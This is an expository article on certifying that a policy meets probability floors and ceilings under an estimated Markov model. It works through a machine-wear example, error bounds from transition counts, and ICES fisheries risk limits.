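# Certifying a policy's acceptability from an estimated Markov model

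## What it means to certify a policy under an estimated model

A Markov model describes a system that moves at random among a set of states, where the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. Engineers use such models for machinery that wears out, firms use them for stock and customers, and reinforcement-learning researchers use them for the environment in which a program acts. The people who decide how to run such a system rarely know its true probabilities. They usually estimate them from records, compute what a proposed policy would lead to, and accept the policy if the computed probability of the good outcome is high enough and that of the bad outcome is low enough.

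Even if that computation is exact, its verdict can be wrong for the real system, because it uses the estimated model. Certifying a policy means proving that the verdict also holds in the real system. The proof needs a bound on how far the estimated probabilities can be from the true ones, and most of the work is finding that bound and calculating its effect over time.

### Chains and policies

Take a machine that is Good, Worn or Failed at each step. An analyst estimates that a Good machine will next be Good with probability 0.90, Worn with probability 0.08 and Failed with probability 0.02. For a Worn machine the three estimates are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Failed is absorbing: a machine that enters this state never leaves it. With one column for each present state and one row for each next state, in the order Good, Worn, Failed, the estimates form the matrix

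$$\hat P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.50 & 0 \\ 0.08 & 0.45 & 0 \\ 0.02 & 0.05 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$\hat P$ is a column-stochastic matrix, or transition operator, because no entry is negative and every column sums to 1. The hat marks it as an estimate of the true matrix $P$, which the analyst never sees. Let the state distribution $p_t$ be the vector of probabilities of the three states at step $t$. Then $p_{t+1} = P p_t$, and a process that evolves this way is called a Markov chain.

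*Structured Stochastic Representations of Integrated Dynamic Strategies* (Vides, 2026) uses columns in this way, but much of the literature uses rows. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) puts the probabilities of leaving state $i$ in row $i$, where they sum to 1, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) also uses rows. A distribution is then a row vector that multiplies the matrix from the left. The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but a formula written in one has to be transposed for use in the other.

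A chain contains no decisions. A Markov decision process adds them: in each state somebody picks an action, and each action $a$ has its own transition matrix $P^a$. A policy is the rule for picking. Kearns and Singh define it as a mapping from states to actions; Lobel and Parr also allow the rule to randomise, so that it picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Once the policy is fixed the decisions disappear again, and what remains is an ordinary Markov chain. Its column for state $s$ is an average of the columns that belong to the actions:

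$$P^\pi_{\cdot s} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P^a_{\cdot s}.$$

If the policy never randomises, the sum has a single term, and we build the chain by taking, for each state, the column of the prescribed action. The machine's matrix is such a chain. It describes the machine under one maintenance routine, and the 0.50 chance of going from Worn back to Good comes from that routine's repairs, so a different routine would have a different matrix.

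### The nominal calculation

Suppose the operator cares about the next five steps, so the horizon is $H = 5$, and will accept a probability of at most $b = 0.15$ that the machine fails in that time. The number $b$ is a risk ceiling. For a good event, the operator instead sets an achievement floor $a$, the lowest acceptable probability of that event. A failed machine stays failed, so the probability that it fails within five steps is the probability that it is Failed at step 5, which is the last entry of $p_5$.

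The machine starts Good, so $p_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ and the first multiplication gives the Good column. At the second step, the Failed entry is the probability that the machine had already failed, plus the probabilities of new failures from Good and from Worn: $0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.042$. Three more multiplications complete the table.

| Step | Good | Worn | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
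| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.8500 | 0.1080 | 0.0420 |
| 3 | 0.8190 | 0.1166 | 0.0644 |
| 4 | 0.7954 | 0.1180 | 0.0866 |
| 5 | 0.7749 | 0.1167 | 0.1084 |

The estimated failure probability is about 0.1084, which is 0.0416 below the ceiling. The routine is therefore nominally acceptable, meaning that its failure probability under the estimated model does not exceed the ceiling, with no allowance for that model's error.

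Estimates like those in $\hat P$ typically come from counting. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson describes the standard method, which is to sample each state-action pair $N$ times, record the fraction of samples that land in each next state, and plan as if those fractions were the true probabilities. Jamieson notes that these fractions are valid transition probabilities. The columns therefore sum to 1 whether they rest on ten observations or ten thousand, so the table above doesn't show how much data supports the estimates.

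Now suppose the true columns are (0.89, 0.08, 0.03) for Good and (0.49, 0.45, 0.06) for Worn, so that in each, one percentage point of probability has moved from Good to Failed. The same five multiplications give a failure probability of 0.1533, and the routine breaks the limit. If the point had instead moved from Failed to Good, the failure probability would be 0.0617. Errors of this size are ordinary, since with 200 observed transitions out of Good, the standard error of the estimate 0.02 is about 0.01. The inequality $0.1084 \le 0.15$ is true of $\hat P$, but it is only evidence about the machine, and the calculation doesn't show how strong that evidence is.

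### Measuring the distance between two models

To turn the evidence into a proof, the analyst needs a measure of how wrong $\hat P$ can be. The L1 distance between two probability vectors is the sum of their absolute differences,

$$\|p - q\|_1 = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The distance between the two Good columns is $0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02$. Identical distributions have distance 0, and distributions with no state in common have distance 2.

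Half of the L1 distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Both vectors sum to 1, so the total excess of $p$ over $q$ in some states equals its total shortfall in the others, and each is half of the L1 distance. An event can include at most all of the excess, so the difference in its probability can't be larger than that. Lobel and Parr derive the same quantity from the overlap between the distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of $p_i$ and $q_i$ over all states and equals $1 - \|p-q\|_1/2$. The two Good columns overlap by 0.99. The factor of 2 matters when comparing papers, because Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, write their L1 limit as $2k$ so that $k$ is a total variation distance, while Lobel and Parr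 state theirs in L1 directly.

For whole matrices the matching measure is the induced norm, the largest L1 distance between corresponding columns:

$$\|\hat P - P\|_1 = \max_s \sum_{s'} |\hat P_{s's} - P_{s's}|.$$

This number is the one-step error, ε. In the example, the Good and Worn columns are each off by 0.02 and the Failed column is exact, so ε = 0.02. The name "induced" refers to a property that much of the later analysis uses: for any vector $x$, $\|(\hat P - P)x\|_1 \le \|\hat P - P\|_1 \|x\|_1$. A state distribution has norm 1, so using $\hat P$ in place of $P$ for one step puts the next distribution off by at most ε, whichever state the machine is in. In the row convention, the same quantity is the largest row distance, so Lobel and Parr transpose their matrices before taking this norm.

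Kearns and Singh instead measure closeness entry by entry, requiring each transition probability to be within some α of its true value. In a model with $N$ states, a column that meets this condition can still be off by as much as $N\alpha$ in L1 distance, so the guarantee must be converted before it can serve as a bound on ε.

A small ε alone is not enough to certify the routine. In the example, one percentage point of probability is misplaced in each column, yet after five steps the failure probability is off by about 4.5 points. The operator needs a margin $m$, a proven bound on the gap between the estimated and true failure probabilities under this routine and over this horizon. The true failure probability is then at most $0.1084 + m$, so a margin of 0.0416 or less would certify the routine.

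### Acceptable rather than best

The operator has asked whether one routine stays within a limit, which is a smaller question than which routine is best. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives a precedent in economics for settling for the smaller question. It argues that real decision-makers lack the information and computing power to find the best alternative, so they look for one that reaches an "aspiration level". A house seller, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. A chess player looks for a good move rather than the best one. For two middle-game positions, Simon estimated that a player had to examine fewer than 100 of about $10^{24}$ legal sequences of sixteen moves.

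Economists call this satisficing, though Simon's 1955 paper uses only the word "satisfactory" for such pay-offs. Simon extended the idea to choices with several kinds of pay-off that have no common measure. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, describe the rule as a vector of minimum pay-offs, where an outcome is good enough only if each component reaches its own minimum. A salary above the minimum does not make up for an intolerable climate. An achievement floor and a risk ceiling work the same way, and Vides, who cites Simon for the idea, keeps the two separate so that a high chance of success cannot offset an excessive chance of harm.

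Simon's 1955 procedure looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The machine's routine could never pass that test, since failure is possible from the first step. The natural fix is to limit the probability of failure instead. Simon's first draft (1953), also titled *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, seems to contain such a limit. One of its rules appears to cap the total probability of pay-offs below a given level. A more important difference is that Simon's aspiration levels fall when the search goes badly, which helps to ensure that something satisfactory turns up. This is plausible as an account of how people choose, but it would defeat the purpose of a certificate. If the operator raised $b$ to 0.20 because 0.15 proved too hard to establish, the certificate would no longer show that the policy met the original limit. Vides therefore rules out silently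 relaxing the limits when no policy passes.

Optimality also makes heavier demands on the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true value and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest value under the estimated model, where value means expected total reward. Write $V$ for true values and $\hat V$ for estimated ones. Lobel and Parr split the loss from using $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = (V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}) + (\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}) + (\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}).$$

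The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the estimated model. Each of the other two parts is the error from evaluating one policy on the estimated model instead of the true one, so the loss is at most twice the largest such error. One of these two policies is the true optimum. The analyst cannot identify it, so the error bound has to cover every policy that might be optimal. Certifying a given policy requires a bound for that policy only, provided that the analyst did not use the same data to choose it.

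The operator also can't decide what to do from a bound on the loss. Mastin and Jaillet study policies computed from estimated transition probabilities and run under the true ones. They show that over $T$ stages without discounting, with rewards between 0 and $\bar R$ per stage, the loss is at most $k \bar R\, T(T+1)$. This bound is useful for anyone who wants to come close to the best available performance. But if the safest possible routine failed with probability 0.20, a routine within 0.01 of it would be nearly optimal and still well over the ceiling. Conversely, a certified routine may be far from the best, since the certificate doesn't measure that gap.

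### Where the method comes from

Error bounds for policies judged on approximate models became a standard tool through work on exploration. Kearns and Singh (1998; journal version 2002) presented an algorithm that learns an unknown decision process by acting in it. The algorithm builds a partial model from the states it has visited often enough, and at each stage it either exploits that model or explores. To determine how many visits are enough, they used their simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's expected return when the model is slightly wrong. One of the later uses that Lobel and Parr list, offline policy evaluation, is close to the operator's position. There, analysts estimate a policy's value from a fixed set of records that some other policy may have generated.

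These results concern expected reward, whereas floors and ceilings concern the probability of events. But an event's probability equals the expected value of a reward of 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A bound on expected reward therefore also bounds the probability if the state records whether the event has occurred, as the machine's Failed state already does.

Vides, in a paper dated 9 September 2026 on the allocation of resources over time, turned such bounds into an explicit classification. He writes that meeting the limits under the fitted model is "a model-relative statement and is not yet a certificate". After allowing for error, the analyst classifies a policy as certified acceptable, certified unacceptable or unresolved. Unresolved is a legitimate result, and the analyst should report it. Vides calls the implication elementary and stresses that it depends on valid error bounds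 and offers no method of obtaining them. Nobody has yet supplied such a bound for the machine, so its routine is nominally acceptable but unresolved.

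## Stating the limits and applying the three-way test

The operator's requirement for the machine combines an event (failure), a horizon (five steps) and a number (at most 0.15). Most decisions also have something the operator wants to happen. Write $E$ for the good event and $B$ for the bad one, and let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be their true probabilities under a policy $\pi$ over the horizon. The policy is acceptable if

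$$R(\pi) \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad C(\pi) \le b.$$

As before, a hat marks a value under the estimated model. When a decision involves several good and bad events, Vides gives each event its own limit and its own set of steps, and an acceptable policy must meet every limit.

### Which event the limit refers to

"The failure probability must stay below 5%" is too vague to test, because it could refer to several quantities. A small change to the machine shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a crew replaces every failed machine, so that a machine that is Failed at one step is Good at the next, and the last column of $\hat P$ becomes (1, 0, 0). Starting from Good, the estimated model gives these values over five steps:

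| Quantity | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Failed at the final step | 0.0232 |
| Largest probability of being Failed at any one step | 0.0232 |
| Failed at least once | 0.1084 |
| Worn at three or more of the five steps | 0.0527 |

Replacement does not affect the chance of a first failure, so the probability of failing at least once is still 0.1084. The probability of finding the machine Failed at a given step is much lower, since the crew clears each failure after one step. The count of Worn steps is an example of a cumulative budget. If each step in Worn loses one unit of output, the probability of losing more than two units is 0.0527. This routine would meet a ceiling of 0.05 on the probability of being Failed at the final step, but not the same ceiling on the probability of ever failing.

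Fisheries scientists found this ambiguity in a real 5% limit. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) tests harvest rules by simulation and usually requires that the probability of a stock's spawning biomass being below a set level not exceed 5%. In ICES's *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for Management Strategy Evaluations (WKGMSE)* (2013), an expert group reviewed past evaluations and found three interpretations of this probability: the average of the yearly probabilities, the largest of them, and the probability of at least one year below the level. In one of the group's examples, the yearly probability climbs to 0.22 in years 3 and 4 and is zero from year 11 on. Over twenty years, the average is 0.03, the largest is 0.22, and the probability of at least one year below the level is 0.42. The probability in the final year is zero, so a limit on that year alone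 would not detect the earlier risk.

The gap can appear even when every year has the same risk. If the risk is exactly 5% in each of twenty years, the largest yearly probability is 5% however the years are correlated, but the probability of at least one bad year varies. It is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$ if the years are independent. If they are almost perfectly correlated, it stays at 0.05, because a stock that is safe in one year is then safe in nearly all of them. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive years, the group's simulations gave 0.26.

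An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can still bound the chance of ever failing, which is at least the largest per-step probability and at most the sum of the per-step probabilities. The upper bound is Boole's inequality, which *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses to replace a joint limit on several constraints with a separate limit on each. For the machine with replacement, the bounds are 0.0232 and 0.1111. A manager using the upper bound to keep the chance of any bad year in twenty below 5% would have to hold each year's risk to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In ICES's simulations, a yearly risk of about 0.003 was low enough for independent years, but 0.046 was low enough for almost perfectly correlated ones, so the limit from the inequality can be far stricter than necessary.

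Which event to limit depends on whether the system can recover from a violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a building that reaches 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C with an aircraft that crashes. The building can return to its comfort range, so limiting the probability of a violation at each step may be adequate. For the aircraft, the limit has to cover the whole flight. ICES chose to limit the largest yearly probability of a dip below the biomass limit because it considered a dip undesirable but not catastrophic, and it allowed managers to request a stricter requirement. For a shrimp stock, the EU and Norway requested at most a 5% probability of a dip in any 20-year period. According to ICES's *Report on the Long-term Management Strategy Evaluation for Northern Shrimp (Pandalus borealis)*, harvest rules chosen under this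 stricter requirement leave roughly 25–35% more spawning biomass in the long term and yield roughly 5–15% less catch.

### Putting the history into the state

The state distribution $p_t$ gives the probability of being in a state at step $t$, but not of having been there at some earlier step. ICES's example of equal yearly risks shows that even the whole sequence $p_1, \dots, p_H$ doesn't determine that probability. The standard remedy is to add the missing history to the state.

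For an event of the "ever" type, one binary variable is enough. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) starts such a flag at 1 if the initial state is safe and updates it by

$$f_{t+1} = f_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_{t+1} \text{ is safe}],$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new state and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Once the flag drops to 0 it stays there. The probability that the whole path was safe is therefore the probability that $f_H = 1$, which the analyst can read from the final distribution.

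This flag puts a Good machine that has never failed and a Good machine that replaced a failed one in different states. If nothing after the first failure matters to the decision, the analyst can merge all the states with flag 0 into one absorbing state. The result is the original three-state machine, whose absorbing Failed state already records whether a failure has occurred.

For a budget, the state must also include an accumulator, a running total $c_{t+1} = c_t + (\text{cost at step } t)$. For the Worn steps, the values 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more" are enough, because all counts of 3 or more lead to the same verdict. The machine then has up to twelve states instead of three. Flags and counters follow fixed rules, so the analyst has a larger matrix to multiply but no new probabilities to estimate. For continuous costs, which are harder to handle, Schmid and colleagues divide the range into cells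 to keep the number of states finite. This approximation introduces an error that a certificate must also cover.

### Reaching the goal without the bad event

Separate limits on $E$ and $B$ only loosely constrain how often the good event happens without the bad one. For the machine with replacement, let $E$ be "Good at step 5" with a floor of 0.80, and let $B$ be "failed at least once" with a ceiling of 0.15. The estimates are 0.8535 and 0.1084, so the routine nominally meets both limits. But the probability that the machine is Good at step 5 without ever having failed is only 0.7749. In the other cases that count towards $E$, a replacement is running.

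In general, the probability of $E$ without $B$ is $\Pr(E)$ minus the probability that both occur, and the two can't occur together more often than $B$ occurs at all. Hence

$$\Pr(E \text{ and not } B) \ge \Pr(E) - \Pr(B) \ge a - b,$$

and since no probability is negative, Vides writes the guarantee as $\max(0, a-b)$. For a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.15 it is 0.65. No better bound follows from the two limits alone. If $E$ has probability 0.80, $B$ has probability 0.15, and $B$ only ever happens along with $E$, the value is exactly 0.65. In the original machine, by contrast, a failed machine can never be Good again, so the two events exclude each other and the floor alone guarantees $a$.

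An operator who needs a policy to both reach the goal and avoid failure should therefore define the two as a single event and set the floor on that event's probability. Verification researchers call reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states a reach-avoid problem, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats it separately from the problem of only staying safe. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) uses the name "constrained reachability" for a slightly different event, in which the path must stay in a safe set until it first hits the goal. Failures after that don't count, so an operator who cares about them has to require avoidance over the full horizon.

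A ceiling also doesn't distinguish accidental failures from deliberate ones. Schmid and colleagues give a one-step example in which a free action always ends in an unsafe state, while an action with a cost of 1 ends safely half of the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the lowest-cost policy chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. It therefore picks certain failure half of the time, because this lowers the expected cost and the ceiling permits it. Schmid and colleagues solve this by minimising the cost of safe paths only, so that choosing to fail no longer lowers the cost.

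### Accept, reject or leave unresolved

Suppose the analyst has a margin for each event, so that

$$|\hat R(\pi) - R(\pi)| \le m_R \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat C(\pi) - C(\pi)| \le m_C.$$

Both margins may depend on the policy, and the analyst derives them from the one-step error. The test then has three possible verdicts:

- The policy is certified acceptable if $\hat R - m_R \ge a$ and $\hat C + m_C \le b$.
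- It is certified unacceptable if $\hat R + m_R < a$ or $\hat C - m_C > b$.
- Otherwise it is unresolved.

If the margins are valid, the true $R$ is at least $\hat R - m_R$ and the true $C$ is at most $\hat C + m_C$. Acceptance requires the first bound to be at least $a$ and the second to be at most $b$, so the true probabilities of an accepted policy meet both limits. Rejection uses the bounds most favourable to the policy. The true $R$ is at most $\hat R + m_R$, so if that is below $a$, the policy misses the floor. The true $C$ is at least $\hat C - m_C$, so if that is above $b$, the policy exceeds the ceiling. Because breaking one limit is enough for rejection but acceptance requires meeting both, an analyst with a valid margin for the bad event and none for the good one can reject some policies but can't accept any. The rejection inequalities are strict because a policy exactly on a limit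 still meets it.

The original machine has only a ceiling, and its estimated failure probability is 0.1084. The verdict depends on the ceiling and the margin:

| Ceiling $b$ | Margin $m_C$ | Range for the true probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.0784 to 0.1384 | Certified acceptable |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0484 to 0.1684 | Unresolved |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0784 to 0.1384 | Certified unacceptable |
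| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0484 to 0.1684 | Unresolved |

The routine can be certified under the operator's ceiling of 0.15 only if the margin is at most about 0.0416. The alternative matrix considered earlier, with a one-step error of 0.02, gives a failure probability 0.0449 above the estimate. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 0.02, a valid margin must cover that matrix and so be at least 0.0449. The routine would then stay unresolved however the analyst computed the margin.

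Margins are never negative, so any policy that meets the tightened limits under the estimated model also meets the original ones. The certified set is therefore contained in the nominal set. When the margins are valid, the certified set is also proven to lie within the set of truly acceptable policies, which is not guaranteed for the nominal set. Nonnegative margins also mean that the test never rejects a nominally acceptable policy, but either certifies it or leaves it unresolved.

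Three-way verdicts were already used in model checking, where software computes whether a model has a stated property. Three-valued logic adds "Unknown" to true and false. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017) describes how researchers have used "Unknown" to signal that a simplified model had lost too much information and needed more detail. ICES applies a similar test to its simulations. If the true probability is 5%, a simulation of 500 runs gives an estimate between 3% and 7% about 95% of the time. An estimate below 3% therefore counts as a pass, one above 7% counts as a failure, and anything in between calls for more runs. More runs reduce the noise in the simulation, but they don't correct for differences between the simulated fish stock and the real one.

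### Slack and reserve

Slack condenses the acceptance test into one number:

$$\rho(\pi) = \min\{\hat R - m_R - a,\;\; b - \hat C - m_C\}.$$

The policy is certified acceptable exactly when $\rho \ge 0$, and the smaller of the two terms corresponds to the limit that is harder to meet. Only the second term applies to the machine, so its slack at the operator's ceiling is $0.0416 - m_C$, which is 0.0116 for a margin of 0.03.

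A policy with negative slack isn't necessarily unacceptable. The rejection conditions hold exactly when at least one of the two terms is below minus twice its own margin. If neither term is that low, a policy with negative slack is unresolved. With the ceiling at 0.05 and a margin of 0.03, the machine's slack is −0.0884, which is below −0.06, so the analyst rejects the routine. With a margin of 0.06, the slack falls to −0.1184, but the threshold falls to −0.12, so the routine is unresolved.

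Vides lets operators who want more than a bare pass set a reserve η, a nonnegative number in units of probability, and require $\rho \ge \eta$. The machine with a margin of 0.03 would meet a reserve of 0.01 and miss one of 0.02. An operator who worries more about one limit than the other can set a separate reserve for each. Vides also tests a declared family of policies this way, and the family passes if at least one member has the required slack. If no member does, the result gives no evidence about policies outside the family.

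### Two probabilities that look alike

Everything so far assumes the margins are valid. When they come from data, the records may be so unrepresentative that the true matrix lies outside the bounds. The coverage failure probability δ is an upper limit on the chance of this. δ is easy to confuse with the risk ceiling $b$ because a certificate usually contains both, as in "risk at most 15%, with 95% confidence".

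The 15% means that if the bounds hold and the operator runs a great many such machines under this routine, no more than about 15% of them will fail within five steps. The 95% means that if analysts repeatedly collected fresh records and computed the bounds in the same way, the bounds would be false for at most 5% of the data sets. More records can lower δ or shrink the margin, but to lower the true failure probability, the operator has to change the routine.

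The two numbers can be combined if the machine's future is independent of the records given the true matrix. Before anyone collects the records, the probability that the analyst will certify the routine and a machine will then fail is at most $\delta + (1-\delta)b = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.1925$. The first term assumes that the machine is certain to fail whenever the bounds are false.

The certificate doesn't support the claim that, given these records, the risk is below 15% with probability 0.95. That claim would need a prior distribution over the possible matrices. Nor does the certificate imply that 95% of all certified routines are acceptable. If analysts tested 1,000 routines that all exceeded the risk ceiling, each with its own records, they might still certify up to 50 of them on average, all wrongly.

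The two numbers also have to be chosen separately. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) starts from the confidence wanted in the final result and divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the estimated parameters. With ten parameters and δ = 0.05, each interval may fail with probability 0.005. When data are plentiful, raising the confidence can have little effect on the bound. In one benchmark with 25,000 samples, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) obtained a lower bound on a probability of 0.733 with confidence 0.975, and 0.73271 with confidence 0.9999. With few observations, the same increase in confidence can widen the margins enough to leave a policy unresolved.

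### Why the limits come first

An analyst who chooses the ceiling after seeing the results can certify any policy by setting $b = \hat C + m_C$. The bound still holds, and it is fine to report it as a bound.

Changing the event or the horizon has the same effect as raising the ceiling, and a reader is less likely to notice. Suppose the ceiling on the probability that the machine with replacement ever fails had been 0.05. The estimate, 0.1084, is more than twice that. If the analyst switches to the largest per-step probability, the estimate becomes 0.0232, and if the analyst keeps the event but shortens the horizon to two steps, it becomes 0.0420. Both are below the unchanged ceiling of 0.05. The operator therefore has to fix the events and the horizon, along with $a$ and $b$, before anyone compares policies. ICES resolved its own ambiguity this way. Its *Criteria for defining multi-annual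 plans as precautionary* applies one stated criterion to medium- and long-lived stocks and a similar one to short-lived species, for all plans evaluated from 2013 onwards.

Limits can still vary with circumstances, as long as a rule set in advance determines which ones apply. Vides allows several "postures", each with its own floor and ceiling, and requires an auditable rule to select one from information available before the action. The expert group at ICES proposed something similar for stocks already below their biomass limit. Such a stock can't have a 95% chance of being above the limit next year, so the group proposed to judge a recovery plan by whether the stock has at least a 95% chance of being above the limit in a year named beforehand.

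The EU wrote its ceiling on risk for Baltic cod, herring and sprat into law. According to Stockholm University's *Comment on ICES' advice* (2025), Article 4.6 of the plan adopted in 2016 requires catch limits that leave less than a 5% probability of a stock falling below its biomass limit. In 2023 the European Commission and the fisheries ministers proposed deleting that article. They were entitled to do so, and because the ceiling was a published rule, anyone could see that they wanted to remove it.

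## Bounding the one-step error of the estimated model from data

The three-way test requires known margins. The analyst computes them from the one-step error ε, but can only bound ε from data, accepting some chance δ that the bound is false.

### From counts to an L1 bound

Suppose the records contain 200 steps that began with a Good machine, of which 180 ended in Good, 16 in Worn and 4 in Failed. Dividing by 200 gives the estimated column (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). In general, let $n$ be the number of recorded steps out of one state and $k$ the number of possible next states. If the $n$ steps are independent draws from the true column $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

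$$\Pr\left(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \varepsilon\right) \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Weissman and four co-authors published this inequality in a 2003 Hewlett-Packard report. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) uses it as the operator would, to bound the error in each column of a model built from historical records.

The total variation distance is half the L1 distance, so if the L1 error is at least ε, the observed frequency of some set of outcomes exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. For a single set chosen in advance, the frequency is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of such an excess is at most $e^{-2n(\varepsilon/2)^2} = e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Of the $2^k$ sets of outcomes, the empty set and the full set always have the right frequency, so adding up the chances for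 the other $2^k - 2$ gives the result.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{2^k - 2}{\delta}}.$$

Since Failed is absorbing, the machine's transition matrix has only two uncertain columns, Good and Worn, with three outcomes each. With δ = 0.05 for the whole matrix, the analyst can allow each column's bound a 0.025 probability of being violated. Then $2\ln(6/0.025) = 10.96$, so $\varepsilon = \sqrt{10.96/n}$ if each column is estimated from $n$ observations. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data. The bound is 0.23 with 200 observations per column and about 0.05 with 4,400.

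This method needs about 27,400 steps out of each state to reach a bound of 0.02, and even that bound is too loose to settle whether the routine stays under the operator's ceiling.

The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. If the estimated columns were the true ones, the average L1 error at $n = 4{,}400$ would be about 0.009 for Good and 0.015 for Worn. The bound is larger because it has to hold with high probability whatever the true column is.

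### Other routes, and the price of more outcomes

Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, bound the average error and then the chance of exceeding it. For an outcome with probability $p_j$, the average absolute error of its observed frequency is at most its standard deviation, which is at most $\sqrt{p_j/n}$. Summed over the outcomes, these terms come to no more than $\sqrt{k/n}$. McDiarmid's inequality then limits the excess. It applies to any function of independent observations that changes little when one observation changes, and changing one observed step moves the L1 error by at most $2/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is therefore no greater than

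$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A cruder method bounds each entry separately with Hoeffding's inequality and adds the bounds. Berend and Kontorovich mention it as a rough estimate and also improve on a 1983 lemma by Devroye. For one column of the machine, with three outcomes and a failure probability of 0.025, the four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bound on the L1 error | Observations for a bound of 0.05 |
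|---|---|---|
| Weissman and co-authors | $3.31/\sqrt n$ | 4,385 |
| Average error plus McDiarmid | $4.45/\sqrt n$ | 7,915 |
| Hoeffding for each entry, then add | $4.97/\sqrt n$ | 9,866 |
| Devroye | $10.94/\sqrt n$ | 47,875 |

At the same failure probability, McDiarmid's bound becomes smaller than Weissman's at about 200 outcomes, and at 1,000 outcomes it is 8% smaller. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (2019), Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, including Weissman, bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions, and convert the result to L1. They claim that for large $k$ the converted bound is tighter than the best L1 inequality they knew of.

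In both Weissman's bound and McDiarmid's, the error grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, $k$. The actual error also grows at this rate when all outcomes are equally likely, because each frequency estimated from $n$ samples is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{kn}$, and $k$ such errors add up to about $\sqrt{k/n}$. Doubling the number of next states therefore doubles the data needed for the same ε.

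*Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2018) disputes a lemma published by Agrawal and Jia in 2017, which bounds the L1 error by $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ whatever the number of outcomes. The paper shows that for $k$ equally likely outcomes and large $n$, the error concentrates around $\sqrt{2(k-1)/(\pi n)}$. With 1,000 outcomes that is $25.2/\sqrt n$, whereas the lemma gives $2.45/\sqrt n$ for δ = 0.05. Qian and colleagues write only that the lemma "may not be correct", but the gap is too large for the lemma to be used in a certificate.

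Columns with a few common outcomes and many rare ones are easier to estimate. According to *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications*, the average error of a frequency follows a square-root rule for most values of the true probability but a linear rule near 0 and 1. In Berend and Kontorovich's version, an outcome with $p_j$ below $1/n$ adds at most $2p_j$ to the average L1 error, so a long list of next states that almost never occur adds little error. However, the analyst doesn't know $p_j$ and so can't assume that the list is harmless. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer give bounds that the analyst can compute entirely from the data and that assume nothing about the true distribution, even when it has infinitely many outcomes.

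An analyst can also reduce $k$ by ruling out transitions in advance. If a model has 100 states but engineers know that each state has only three possible successors, then $k = 3$. This knowledge has to come from outside the data, since a possible transition may be missing from the records.

### Intervals for single entries

An operator with a risk ceiling cares most about the entries that lead to failure, and an L1 bound is loose for these. At $n = 4{,}400$, the bound of 0.05 allows any single entry to be off by up to 0.025. The estimated failure probability in the Good column is 0.02, so the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.045.

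The Clopper–Pearson interval treats one entry at a time and uses the exact binomial distribution. Suppose $x$ of $n$ steps led to the next state in question, and the interval may miss the true probability with chance τ. The upper end is the largest probability at which a count of $x$ or fewer still has a chance of at least τ/2. The lower end is the smallest probability at which a count of $x$ or more has that chance. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give both ends as quantiles of the beta distribution:

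$$\text{lower} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\left(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, x,\, n-x+1\right), \qquad \text{upper} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\, x+1,\, n-x\right).$$

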